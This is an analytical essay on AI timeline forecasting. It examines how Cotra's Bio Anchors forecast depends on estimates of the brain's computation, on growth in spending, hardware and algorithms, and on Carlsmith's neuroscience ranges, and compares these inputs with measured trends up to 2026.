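Errors in the synapse count and firing rate partly offset each other, because the brain's energy supply is limited and a brain with more synapses can sustain fewer spikes. Complete cancellation would narrow the combined range to the two orders of magnitude from operations per spike, but the estimate that 40 to 450 trillion spikes pass through the cortex's synapses each second still spans 1.05 orders. Combining this with the two orders for operations per spike gives √(1.05² + 2²), or about 2.3 orders, with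 operations per spike accounting for 78 percent of the variance.

With steeper scaling and growth of 3.6 times a year, a range of 2.3 orders of magnitude corresponds to 7.3 years. Knowing the exact number of synapses and spikes would reduce this only to 6.5 years, while knowing the exact number of operations per spike would reduce it to 3.4 years.

The whole forecast contains much more uncertainty than this. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. With steeper scaling, the 2.3 orders in the brain figure become about four, which would be roughly 3 percent of the variance if the two spans express similar confidence. In the same interview, she called the brain's FLOP/s the most important parameter to get right because it features in every anchor, though the human brain figure doesn't affect the evolution anchor. In her report, she names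 the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. Both can be true, because the brain figure can affect most of the calculation without being its least certain input.

### When growth slows down

The formula assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate throughout the shift, but Cotra's inputs include a slowdown in spending growth. Hadshar quotes her expectation that spending on the largest training run would double about every two years between 2025 and 2040, keep growing until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output, and then grow with that economy at about 3 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1 percent of American output in 2021 at $233 billion. If the economy grows at 3 percent a year, and spending doubles every two years from $100 billion in 2040, spending reaches the 1 percent ceiling around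 2044.

The table below assumes that the price of compute and the computation an algorithm needs both halve every 2.5 years until they level off. Once they level off, making up an order of magnitude in required compute takes longer.

| Conditions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per order, direct | Years per order, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs, 2025 to 2040 | 2.4× | 2.6 | 4.7 |
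| After spending reaches its ceiling | 1.8× | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| After prices also stop falling | 1.4× | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| After algorithms also stop improving | 1.03× | 78 | 140 |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Hadshar's analysis | 2.0× | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The same tenfold revision can therefore delay the forecast by less than three years or by most of a century, depending on when the developer has to supply the extra compute. Cotra's published median of 2052 falls after spending reaches its ceiling. A tenfold increase in the brain figure would delay the neural-network anchors by about seven years at that point, about twice the 3.2 years in the earlier table.

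Since 2025, actual spending has risen much faster than Cotra's schedule, so it would reach the ceiling sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page for November 2026 reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. That figure covers all of Anthropic's computing, while Cotra's ceiling applies to one training run. If a single run took the whole budget, fourfold growth would carry it past the $233 billion ceiling in about 1.3 years. A comment under a 2025 forecast, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $400 million, about 6 percent of a $7 billion compute bill. At that share, reaching the ceiling would take about 3.3 years. In either case, spending on a single run would pass the ceiling by about 2030 unless growth slowed from its 2026 pace.

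John Crox, who wrote the 2025 forecast, expects much the same. Crox argues that after about 2030, each new generation of models would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies would hesitate unless AI already looked close to automating most work. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the turning point around 2029 if AI hasn't become a transformative commercial success by then. It estimates that developers would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, with each order of magnitude taking about twice as long as it does now.

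Slower spending may also hold back algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so progress depends on how fast compute grows. They use this assumption to project AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability.

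Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues then replace the past trend with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. With this change, the model forecasts systems that complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It forecasts systems that complete them 80 percent of the time seven years later than it did under the past trend. This delay is longer because the higher target takes longer to reach, so more of the remaining growth happens at the slower pace.

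The evidence for the model is reasonable but limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They partly explained the flattening by adjusting for the amount of data used to train each model, but they don't regard the test as decisive.

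Their parameters also show how sharply the conversion can change. They cite an estimate that a 1 percent rise in research input, which combines experimental compute and researchers' labour, eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 0.95 percent. Their main model treats compute as the only input, so if compute grows 3.6 times a year, effective compute grows about 12 times a year and an order of magnitude takes eleven months. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses compute growth of 1.35 times a year for a continuation of current price trends together with economic growth. At that rate, effective compute would grow only 1.8 times a year, and an order of magnitude would take almost four years.

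AI could also reduce the time that later orders of magnitude take. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI speeds up algorithmic research without more chips. Davidson's model allows for AI doing research. In Crox's central version of that model, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029, or one every two or three months. At that speed, even the dendrite-based estimate would delay the forecast date by little more than a year with direct scaling, provided AI had become useful enough to start the acceleration before developers met the higher requirement. That condition is hard to satisfy if the higher brain figure also means that useful AI needs more compute.

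A training run can also take a long time to finish after it becomes affordable. Filan gave the example of a run needing 10^30 FLOP on a computer that performs 10^20 FLOP/s, which would take about 10^5 days. Cotra replied that developers can often process many training examples in parallel, so the run need not take that long. She was less sure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, where each example may last for years. The conversion from FLOP to dates omits this delay.

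### Averaging over the anchors

Cotra's forecast combines six anchors, and the compute each one requires scales with the brain figure raised to a different exponent. The weighted average of these exponents is 1.3, counting zero for the evolution anchor and for the 10 percent chance that no anchor is enough. The forecast's median doesn't scale by exactly that exponent, because it depends most on the anchors whose requirements are close to the median.

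A simplified version of the forecast roughly shows the effect. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with Cotra's median and weight and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. (She uses about five for some of the main uncertainties.) The median requirement for the weighted mixture is about 10^35.2 FLOP. With her growth inputs, a developer could afford that in about 2049, reasonably close to her published 2052.

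| Human brain, FLOP/s | Median training requirement, FLOP | Year it becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^32.0 | 2039 |
| 10^14 | 10^33.6 | 2044 |
| 10^15 | 10^35.2 | 2049 |
| 10^16 | 10^36.8 | 2056 |
| 10^17 | 10^38.3 | 2062 |

A tenfold increase in the brain figure raises the median requirement by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.8 for the neural-network anchors alone. Changing the standard deviation to three or five orders of magnitude barely alters this. The other anchors therefore reduce the effect only modestly, and slower growth after 2044 more than offsets that reduction. Across Carlsmith's whole range, the date moves by about 22 years, compared with 13 years under the simple formula with growth of 3.6 times a year and a scaling exponent of 1.8. If the revision from 100 to 86 billion neurons lowered the brain figure in proportion, the date would be about five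 months earlier.

The date in the first row is probably too early. Cotra reduces the probability of requirements so low that somebody could already have met them, and this correction would affect more of the distribution at 10^13 FLOP/s. The date in the last row may also be too early, because the calculation assumes that prices and algorithms improve without slowing.

A revision is diluted much more when it affects only one anchor. A tenfold increase in the lifetime requirement alone moves the mixture's median by only about 0.02 orders of magnitude, or a few weeks, because that anchor has a weight of 5 percent and most of its distribution is already below the median. Raising the medium-horizon anchor alone by 1.8 orders of magnitude moves the median by 0.8, because this anchor has the largest weight and lies near the middle of the mixture.

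The dendrite-based estimate is too large for this kind of averaging. It would raise the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 to nearly 10^46 FLOP. That is about 100,000 times the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, so training one network would take far more computation than repeating the evolution of every nervous system. A forecaster who accepted the higher figure would have to reconsider the anchors' weights, and probably the estimate for worm neurons, before estimating a date.

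Other ways of combining the anchors would give different shifts. The discussion under *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mentions weighting each estimate by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If all six anchors had equal variance, a tenfold increase in the brain figure would then raise the combined estimate by about 1.2 orders of magnitude. This weighting would also make the combined range much narrower, but it suits independent measurements of one quantity, and five of these six anchors share the same brain figure. An error in that figure would affect all five, so the narrow range would give false confidence.

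### Published tests of the forecast

Most published tests of Bio Anchors change something other than the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra told Filan that she tried weighting all six anchors equally, and also tried using only the three neural-network anchors, equally weighted. The medians were similar to her final one, although weighting all six equally gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor, which has a horizon of hours to days, also barely changes the estimates. But these checks vary the weights, and a forecast using only that anchor could have the same median and still be more sensitive to the brain figure, because no other anchors would reduce the effect of the exponent of 1.8.

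Astral Codex Ten says Cotra did a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit", by discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers an adjustable version of the model. It suggests that a more formal analysis, with ranges for the growth rates instead of single values, might have shown that those rates were crucial.

Hadshar tests the growth rates but not the training requirement, and describes the model as very sensitive to that requirement. Low enough values, Hadshar warns, would permit very short timelines even with the superforecasters' slower growth. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs give a date of about 2065, and their most conservative ones give a date after 2100. The shift from Cotra's median of 2050 to the superforecasters' median of 2090 is larger than the shift the simplified forecast produces across Carlsmith's entire range for the brain.

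*Simplified bio-anchors* varies the efficiency of computation relative to the brain. It takes 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's study, multiplies by a billion seconds for a human lifetime, and gets 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. It then plots further ranges for algorithms 100 times more or less efficient than the brain. It shows when the available compute would cross each range under several assumptions about spending and prices, but doesn't assign a probability to each year. In one scenario, the yearly fall in prices slows to a twentieth of its current rate by 2050. Prices would then fall by little more than a factor of ten in total, so revising a requirement up a hundredfold could put it out of reach unless spending rose to cover the difference. The paper deliberately leaves out algorithmic progress, on the grounds that developers who reach the required compute only after decades of research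 should by then have algorithms about as efficient as nature's. Counting algorithmic gains separately would then make the forecast too optimistic.

Crox's update of Davidson's model directly tests the conversion from orders of magnitude to years, although it changes the training requirement for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. Crox estimated how much AI research 2024 systems could already automate and lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude. With Davidson's original growth inputs, about 2.5 times a year, the date moved eight years, from 2040 to 2032. The simple formula predicts a slightly larger shift of 9.3 years, probably because it leaves out how AI speeds up research before full automation.

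With faster growth inputs, the same cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude moved the date six years, from late 2034 to late 2028. Crox puts measured growth at about 12 times a year, and at that rate the formula gives a shift of only 3.4 years. Growth inside the model was probably slower, because Crox entered the measured rates with conservative assumptions. The formula's estimate was more than 40 percent too low in this case and about 16 percent too high in the other.

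## What the years since 2020 showed about the sources of error

It is too early to score Cotra's median date of 2050, but her inputs can now be compared with six years of data. She had to forecast how much developers would spend on their largest training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

### Physical compute was close to the forecast

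Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra guessed that the largest run of 2020 used two to eight times AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was very good, given that compute grew several hundredfold or more between 2020 and 2025.

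Some of the match is luck. Cotra's forecast had no term for longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Her spending figure may have offset this omission by being too high, since GPT-4.5, one of the biggest runs of early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million.

Cotra had expected to do worse. She thought her hardware price forecasts were the most likely of all her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had read none of the semiconductor industry's technical reports and interviewed no hardware experts. The superforecasters of 2022 had two more years of data and a nearer target date, but Hadshar found that some of their forecasts for 2024 were already inaccurate in 2023.

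### Two different 3.6s

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth assumed in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used the comparison in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Bio Anchors. The figures for expected growth (3.6 times a year) and measured growth (10.7 times a year) come from that retrospective.

The forecasters' 3.6 combines growth in physical compute of about 2.8 times a year with algorithmic improvement of about 30 percent a year. Alexander's figure for the measured growth in physical compute alone is also 3.6. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives roughly 10.7.

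Crox instead puts growth at 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original settings and about 12 times a year in the measured trend, where physical compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. At 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years rather than 1.8.

The estimated share of the error that came from algorithms also depends on the choice of figures. By Alexander's numbers, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Davidson's settings imply that physical compute roughly doubles each year and algorithms improve by a little over 20 percent, so by Crox's numbers the algorithms' share is only slightly more than half. Cotra's own schedule had physical compute growing by a factor of three to four a year until 2025, not far below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI now reports for the period since 2020, so most of her error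 in those years came from algorithms.

The retrospective also overstates how much faster growth contributed to the new date. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. But in Crox's original, faster growth alone moves the date from 2040 only to late 2034, and the rest of the change comes from Crox's lower training requirement. The 2030 figure is an average over three scenarios that include both changes, with dates of 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035. Crox attributes about half of the total shift to growth.

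### Why the algorithm forecast was low

Algorithmic progress was Cotra's least researched input, and her main evidence for it was OpenAI's study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown (2020). The best system of 2019 matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra mentions only one other systematic study, from 2013, which she chose not to examine in detail. Christiano, who was familiar with it, thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then slowed the rate further, reasoning that researchers could tune a classifier directly against its benchmark, whereas a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this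 adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

Her halving time of two to three years means an improvement of about 1.3 times a year. The measured gain was threefold a year, which means halving every seven or eight months. Rounding down from the classifier study's rate of 1.7 explains less than a third of that gap, because that rate was itself much too low.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings on it. Scale may also matter. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some techniques save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A study that holds performance at the 2012 level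 would largely miss the savings from such a technique.

The error in algorithmic progress is large compared with any revision of the neuron count. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3 falls behind by about 0.36 orders of magnitude every year, or more than two orders between 2020 and 2026. Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion lowers the training requirement by at most 0.12 orders, even with the steeper scaling of the neural-network anchors, and the error in algorithmic progress added up to that much every four months.

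In a rough calculation, the simplified mixture of Cotra's six anchors gives a date of about 2049 with her growth inputs. If her forecast for physical compute stays the same but algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, the date moves to about 2034. Using measured growth in physical compute as well moves it to about 2031. To reach 2034 by changing only the brain figure, a forecaster would have to set it below 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

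These dates are probably too early. The calculation omits Cotra's ceiling on total algorithmic gains, although the 2034 date requires algorithms millions of times better than those of 2020. The 2031 date requires a run of about 10^30 FLOP, and Crox thought that energy supply might start to limit training runs at around 10^29. The supply of new AI chips may also limit them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute has grown. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips.

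Algorithmic progress may have sped up again in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a logarithmic measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, analysed these losses with colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This doesn't show that effective compute is growing seven times as fast, because capability scores have not accelerated as much and the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

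### How far training has come towards the anchors

In December 2026 two of Anthropic's co-founders disclosed that its training runs were smaller than most people had assumed. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Some models may have taken more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the larger Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Anthropic's next big run might use 1.5 × 10^27.

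Cotra's anchors estimate the compute required with 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to credit newer models with the algorithmic gains since then. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the gain is about 240-fold by 2025 and 730-fold by 2026.

| | Physical FLOP | Equivalent with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | not applicable |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | below 7 × 10^28 |
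| Larger Claude models (a guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^29 |
| Lifetime anchor, median | | 10^28 |
| Short-horizon anchor, median | | 10^31 |

By this measure, the largest models have passed the lifetime anchor by a factor of 10 to 20 but are still about 50 to 100 times short of the short-horizon anchor. None has reached even the lifetime anchor in physical operations alone, though a developer could soon do so by using more hardware. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 a single site will have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month. GPT-4 took 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so that site could perform 10^28 FLOP in about two months.

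Developers have passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, but this is little evidence about how much computation the brain does. If the true requirement is 10^30 FLOP, the brain might run at 10^18 FLOP/s and Cotra's multiplier of 1,000 might be right, or the brain might run at 10^15 FLOP/s and machines might need a million times the computation of a human lifetime. Training results so far can't distinguish these cases. They also test only the part of the anchor's distribution that developers have passed, and Cotra gave the whole anchor a weight of 5 percent.

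Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor "ruled out" because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still fall short of general intelligence. But Cotra's horizon applies to training, and a model that learns from second-long examples may still complete day-long tasks. If anything, the success of models trained largely to predict the next word supports the shorter horizons. At the measured growth rate, training compute is still a year or two from reaching the short-horizon median.

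The computation needed to run a model can be compared more directly with the brain figure. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's Opus models has about 450 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses to process each word or word fragment. A network performs roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each fragment, and a person reads four or five fragments a second, so the model would use about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra's median for a transformative model was 10^16, about 2,500 times as much. Even the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain is above the model's figure.

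This large gap has more than one explanation. The parameter count is an outsider's guess. Reading speed covers only text, while a brain processes sight, sound and movement at the same time. A model may also write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives a short answer. The comparison is some evidence that economically valuable mental work needs less than 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but not that the brain itself computes less than Carlsmith thought, since he asked about everything a person can do.

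### Was the method sound?

Alexander partly defends Bio Anchors. Progress since 2020 has been smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra assumed and many critics didn't, and with correct growth rates the forecast would have looked prescient. The odd anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.) Alexander thinks the blogger Nostalgebraist came closest of the early critics, by arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist was referring to Moore's law, the long-running growth in chip performance, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

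In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one user rejects most of this and sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argued that nobody could get the date from quantities so loosely connected to how intelligence works. Multiplying rough guesses can work when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel, so five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. But if one of the quantities has no bearing on the question, the answer can be off by any amount. The user sees the nematode calculation as a sign of this. An economist who predicted 2.5 percent growth by averaging in the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens would not deserve more trust because the two extremes cancelled. The user has the stronger argument here, since opposite errors that happen to balance are no evidence that the anchors in the middle are right.

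The reply is less convincing in its claim that Cotra got the computation required for general AI seriously wrong. Nobody has built transformative AI by her definition, so the requirement is untested. Crox's cut to the requirement in Davidson's model depends on a judgment that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Cotra's original requirement, combined with measured growth, gives a date around 2031, well within the range of current forecasts. Those forecasts could be wrong, so the agreement doesn't prove that her requirement was right.

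The two sides also disagree about whether AI has had the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models that reason at length before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count. According to the reply, it explains much of the recent speed-up, since GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

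Figures published since then favour the reply. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but 机器之心 gives them scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the later o3 but scores 12 points worse. A single measure of effective compute can still count such gains as "algorithmic progress", but Cotra's evidence on image classifiers did not point to them. One commenter under the reply defends her by arguing that long reasoning soon becomes expensive and that reinforcement learning is at least 1,000 times less efficient than pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning may have provided a one-time boost.

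Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms more weight than either side does. According to 机器之心, he thinks they now matter so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Compute would perhaps still be the most important resource, because researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the size of the largest run, which Bio Anchors forecast well, would no longer indicate how capable the best models are.

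### What forecasts rest on now

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. At that pace they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that milestone at least a year later, even without a slowdown in compute growth.

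This method doesn't use a brain figure, but it still needs a threshold. Astral Codex Ten cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI could begin seriously improving itself once its horizon reaches somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. A fourfold error in that threshold would shift the date by about seven months if the trend held. A threshold in real working time may also correspond to a quite different horizon on METR's tasks, which have clearer goals than most jobs.

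METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, the feedback that Davidson's model had to assume. Outsiders can't easily use the result in a forecast because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Expert judgment still varies widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster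 2047. The experts' median happens to match the one Cotra gave in 2020, though hers was for a different milestone.

A few models still use biology. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents Davidson's model as a combination of Cotra's framework and earlier economic models of automation. The model originally took its training requirement from Cotra's framework, but Crox's update replaces that requirement with an extrapolation from existing systems. The update assumes that going from 1 percent to full automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, a gap that Davidson estimated from seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. It therefore still draws on a little neuroscience, but it no longer uses an estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s. The LessWrong reply says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also kept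 Cotra's general approach but used his own estimate of the compute required. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* still uses Carlsmith's range directly, to estimate how late advanced AI could arrive if algorithms turn out no better than nature's.

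## Whether the stated ranges reflect the neuroscience

A forecaster can get a date wrong and still have been honest about its uncertainty. Three tests help to judge that honesty: disclosure (whether the author told readers what was in doubt), width (whether the range is about as broad as the evidence requires) and coverage (whether the range allows for errors in the inputs that could change the answer most). An author can pass one test and fail another, for example by admitting that a number is a guess and then treating it as exact in every calculation.

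### The cell counts

Neuron totals have the most poorly reported uncertainty, though they matter least to the forecasts. Papers commonly quote 86 billion with no interval, while Goriely's calculation puts the average for men anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Carlsmith writes "around 100 billion" in the text and gives 86.1 ± 8.1 billion only in a note. The ± 8.1 billion is the spread among four brains, but a reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error. His estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would be the same with either figure.

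Carlsmith's synapse range of 10^14 to 10^15 summarizes the literature and has no confidence level. One of his notes cites AI Impacts for a much narrower range, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Measurements of human tissue support roughly 10^14 to 5 × 10^14, so his range extends above the measured range but not below it. The lack of margin at the bottom is a weakness because the measurements come from very few people. The 2001 count used five brains, the entorhinal study used three, and the cubic millimetre of temporal cortex came from one patient. A few more samples could lower the estimated total below 10^14.

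Carlsmith chose an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, although the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz and recordings from living animals usually fall between 0.01 and 10 Hz. He trusted the energy budget more, and Lennie had treated 0.94 Hz as an overestimate. By Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 Hz in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Later work found that spikes use less energy than Lennie assumed, and correcting for this raises the 0.94 Hz to about 1.5 Hz. The top of Carlsmith's range is therefore slightly too low, by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude. He notes that a rate of 10 Hz would raise his high estimates by an order of magnitude.

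### The case for Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's final range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, is wider than independent errors in his inputs would justify. He also warns readers that he isn't an expert in neuroscience, that his reading was not comprehensive, and that he relied partly on experts' intuitions and unpublished papers. He adds that he made no allowance for doubts about how reliable published neuroscience is.

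Some of Carlsmith's evidence suggests that the range is too high. In one study of patients whose surgeons had removed or disconnected half the brain to treat severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53. Some reports, which other researchers dispute, also describe people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence seems hardly affected. Carlsmith doesn't lower his estimate, because he wants it to include enough computation for everything a brain can do, and some skills may need the missing parts.

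Simulating a mechanism can also take far more computation than doing its job. One team simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. Their computer ran at about a billion cycles per second but simulated only about 1,000 of the chip's cycles per second, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's. If neurons and synapses are like transistors in this respect, a compute estimate based on counting them will be much too high.

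### The case against it

Carlsmith describes his choices of low and high values as "neither principled nor fully independent". He attaches no probability to the range as a whole, so reading it as a 90 or 95 percent interval adds a claim he didn't make. He does give probabilities for other thresholds: he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He doesn't say how likely it is that the requirement exceeds 10^17.

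Carlsmith's choice of experts may have pushed the range down. He spoke to people who had relevant expertise, were willing to talk, came recommended by other experts, or were connected to his professional circle. He suspects that selecting them this way favoured people who expect low compute requirements, but he makes no numerical correction. Nobody knows how large the correction should be, since there is no survey of a representative sample of neuroscientists to compare with.

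It is even harder to put a range on the level of detail. Carlsmith found that experts tended to start from one of two defaults. Some started with simple models that had worked reasonably well and asked for evidence that a computer needs anything more. Others started with the full biological complexity and asked for evidence that a modeller can safely leave any of it out. Neuroscience can't yet provide either kind of evidence, so the answer depends heavily on which default an expert starts from.

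Better recordings alone may not settle the matter. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. He therefore had to rely on judgement, and he distinguishes the evidence a neuroscientist should demand from the bet a forecaster has to make now.

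Carlsmith lists eight ways in which the range could be too low. For instance, neurons in an owl's hearing system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, so a computer might have to update its model much more often than he assumes. With so many possibilities, it seems likely that at least one is real. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one would be 57 percent. Carlsmith replies that they are probably correlated, since a brain that does sophisticated computation inside its synapses is more likely to do it in its dendrites as well. If all eight were perfectly correlated, the probability would be only 10 percent.

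But because the possibilities are correlated, if one turned out to be real, several others probably would too, and the requirement could exceed 10^17 by a large factor. The correlation is a good reason to keep the centre of the estimate where it is, but also to lengthen its upper tail. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 leaves out that tail, although his statement about 10^21 provides some of it.

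Carlsmith does very well on disclosure, and his range is wide enough for the cell counts. It covers the level of detail only for readers who also remember the 10 percent, and not all do. In his 2022 review of Cotra's report, *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander writes that the brain "probably uses" 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, partly on the grounds that most experts gave that number. Carlsmith had written that such a budget was plausibly enough to match the brain, and that some experts were sympathetic and others more sceptical. Alexander also explains the estimate using 10^15 synapses as if that were the count, when it is the top of Carlsmith's range.

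### Kidneys, leaves and the efficiency penalty

Cotra kept most of Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain and added two orders of magnitude for the step from brain to machine. Her combined distribution of training requirements spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. One critic, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, doubts that her arguments should make even someone who starts out knowing very little much less uncertain about the date, which is close to the opposite of accusing her of overconfidence.

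In a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph made a newer criticism, about the step from the brain to the machine. According to him, Cotra estimated that machines are about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. This is presumably an intermediate figure, since her final penalty was one order. She based it on comparisons between technology and nature: dialysis machines are much less efficient than kidneys, solar panels are more efficient than leaves, and a V100 chip uses more energy per operation than a brain. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020, and that someone who made them 20 years earlier or later would have got much the same answer.

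This matters because Cotra's model counts algorithmic progress from a particular starting date. If a forecaster had applied the same penalty in 2000, with all else equal, and algorithms halved the requirement every 2.5 years, it would have fallen 256-fold by 2020, to 2.4 orders of magnitude below Cotra's requirement for that year. With her growth inputs, the forecast date would be about six years earlier if the requirement could be met before 2040, or about nine years earlier around her median of 2052. A forecaster who applied the same penalty in 2040 would get a later date than hers. The forecast date would therefore keep getting later as new forecasters repeated the exercise, even if nobody learned anything new about brains or machines.

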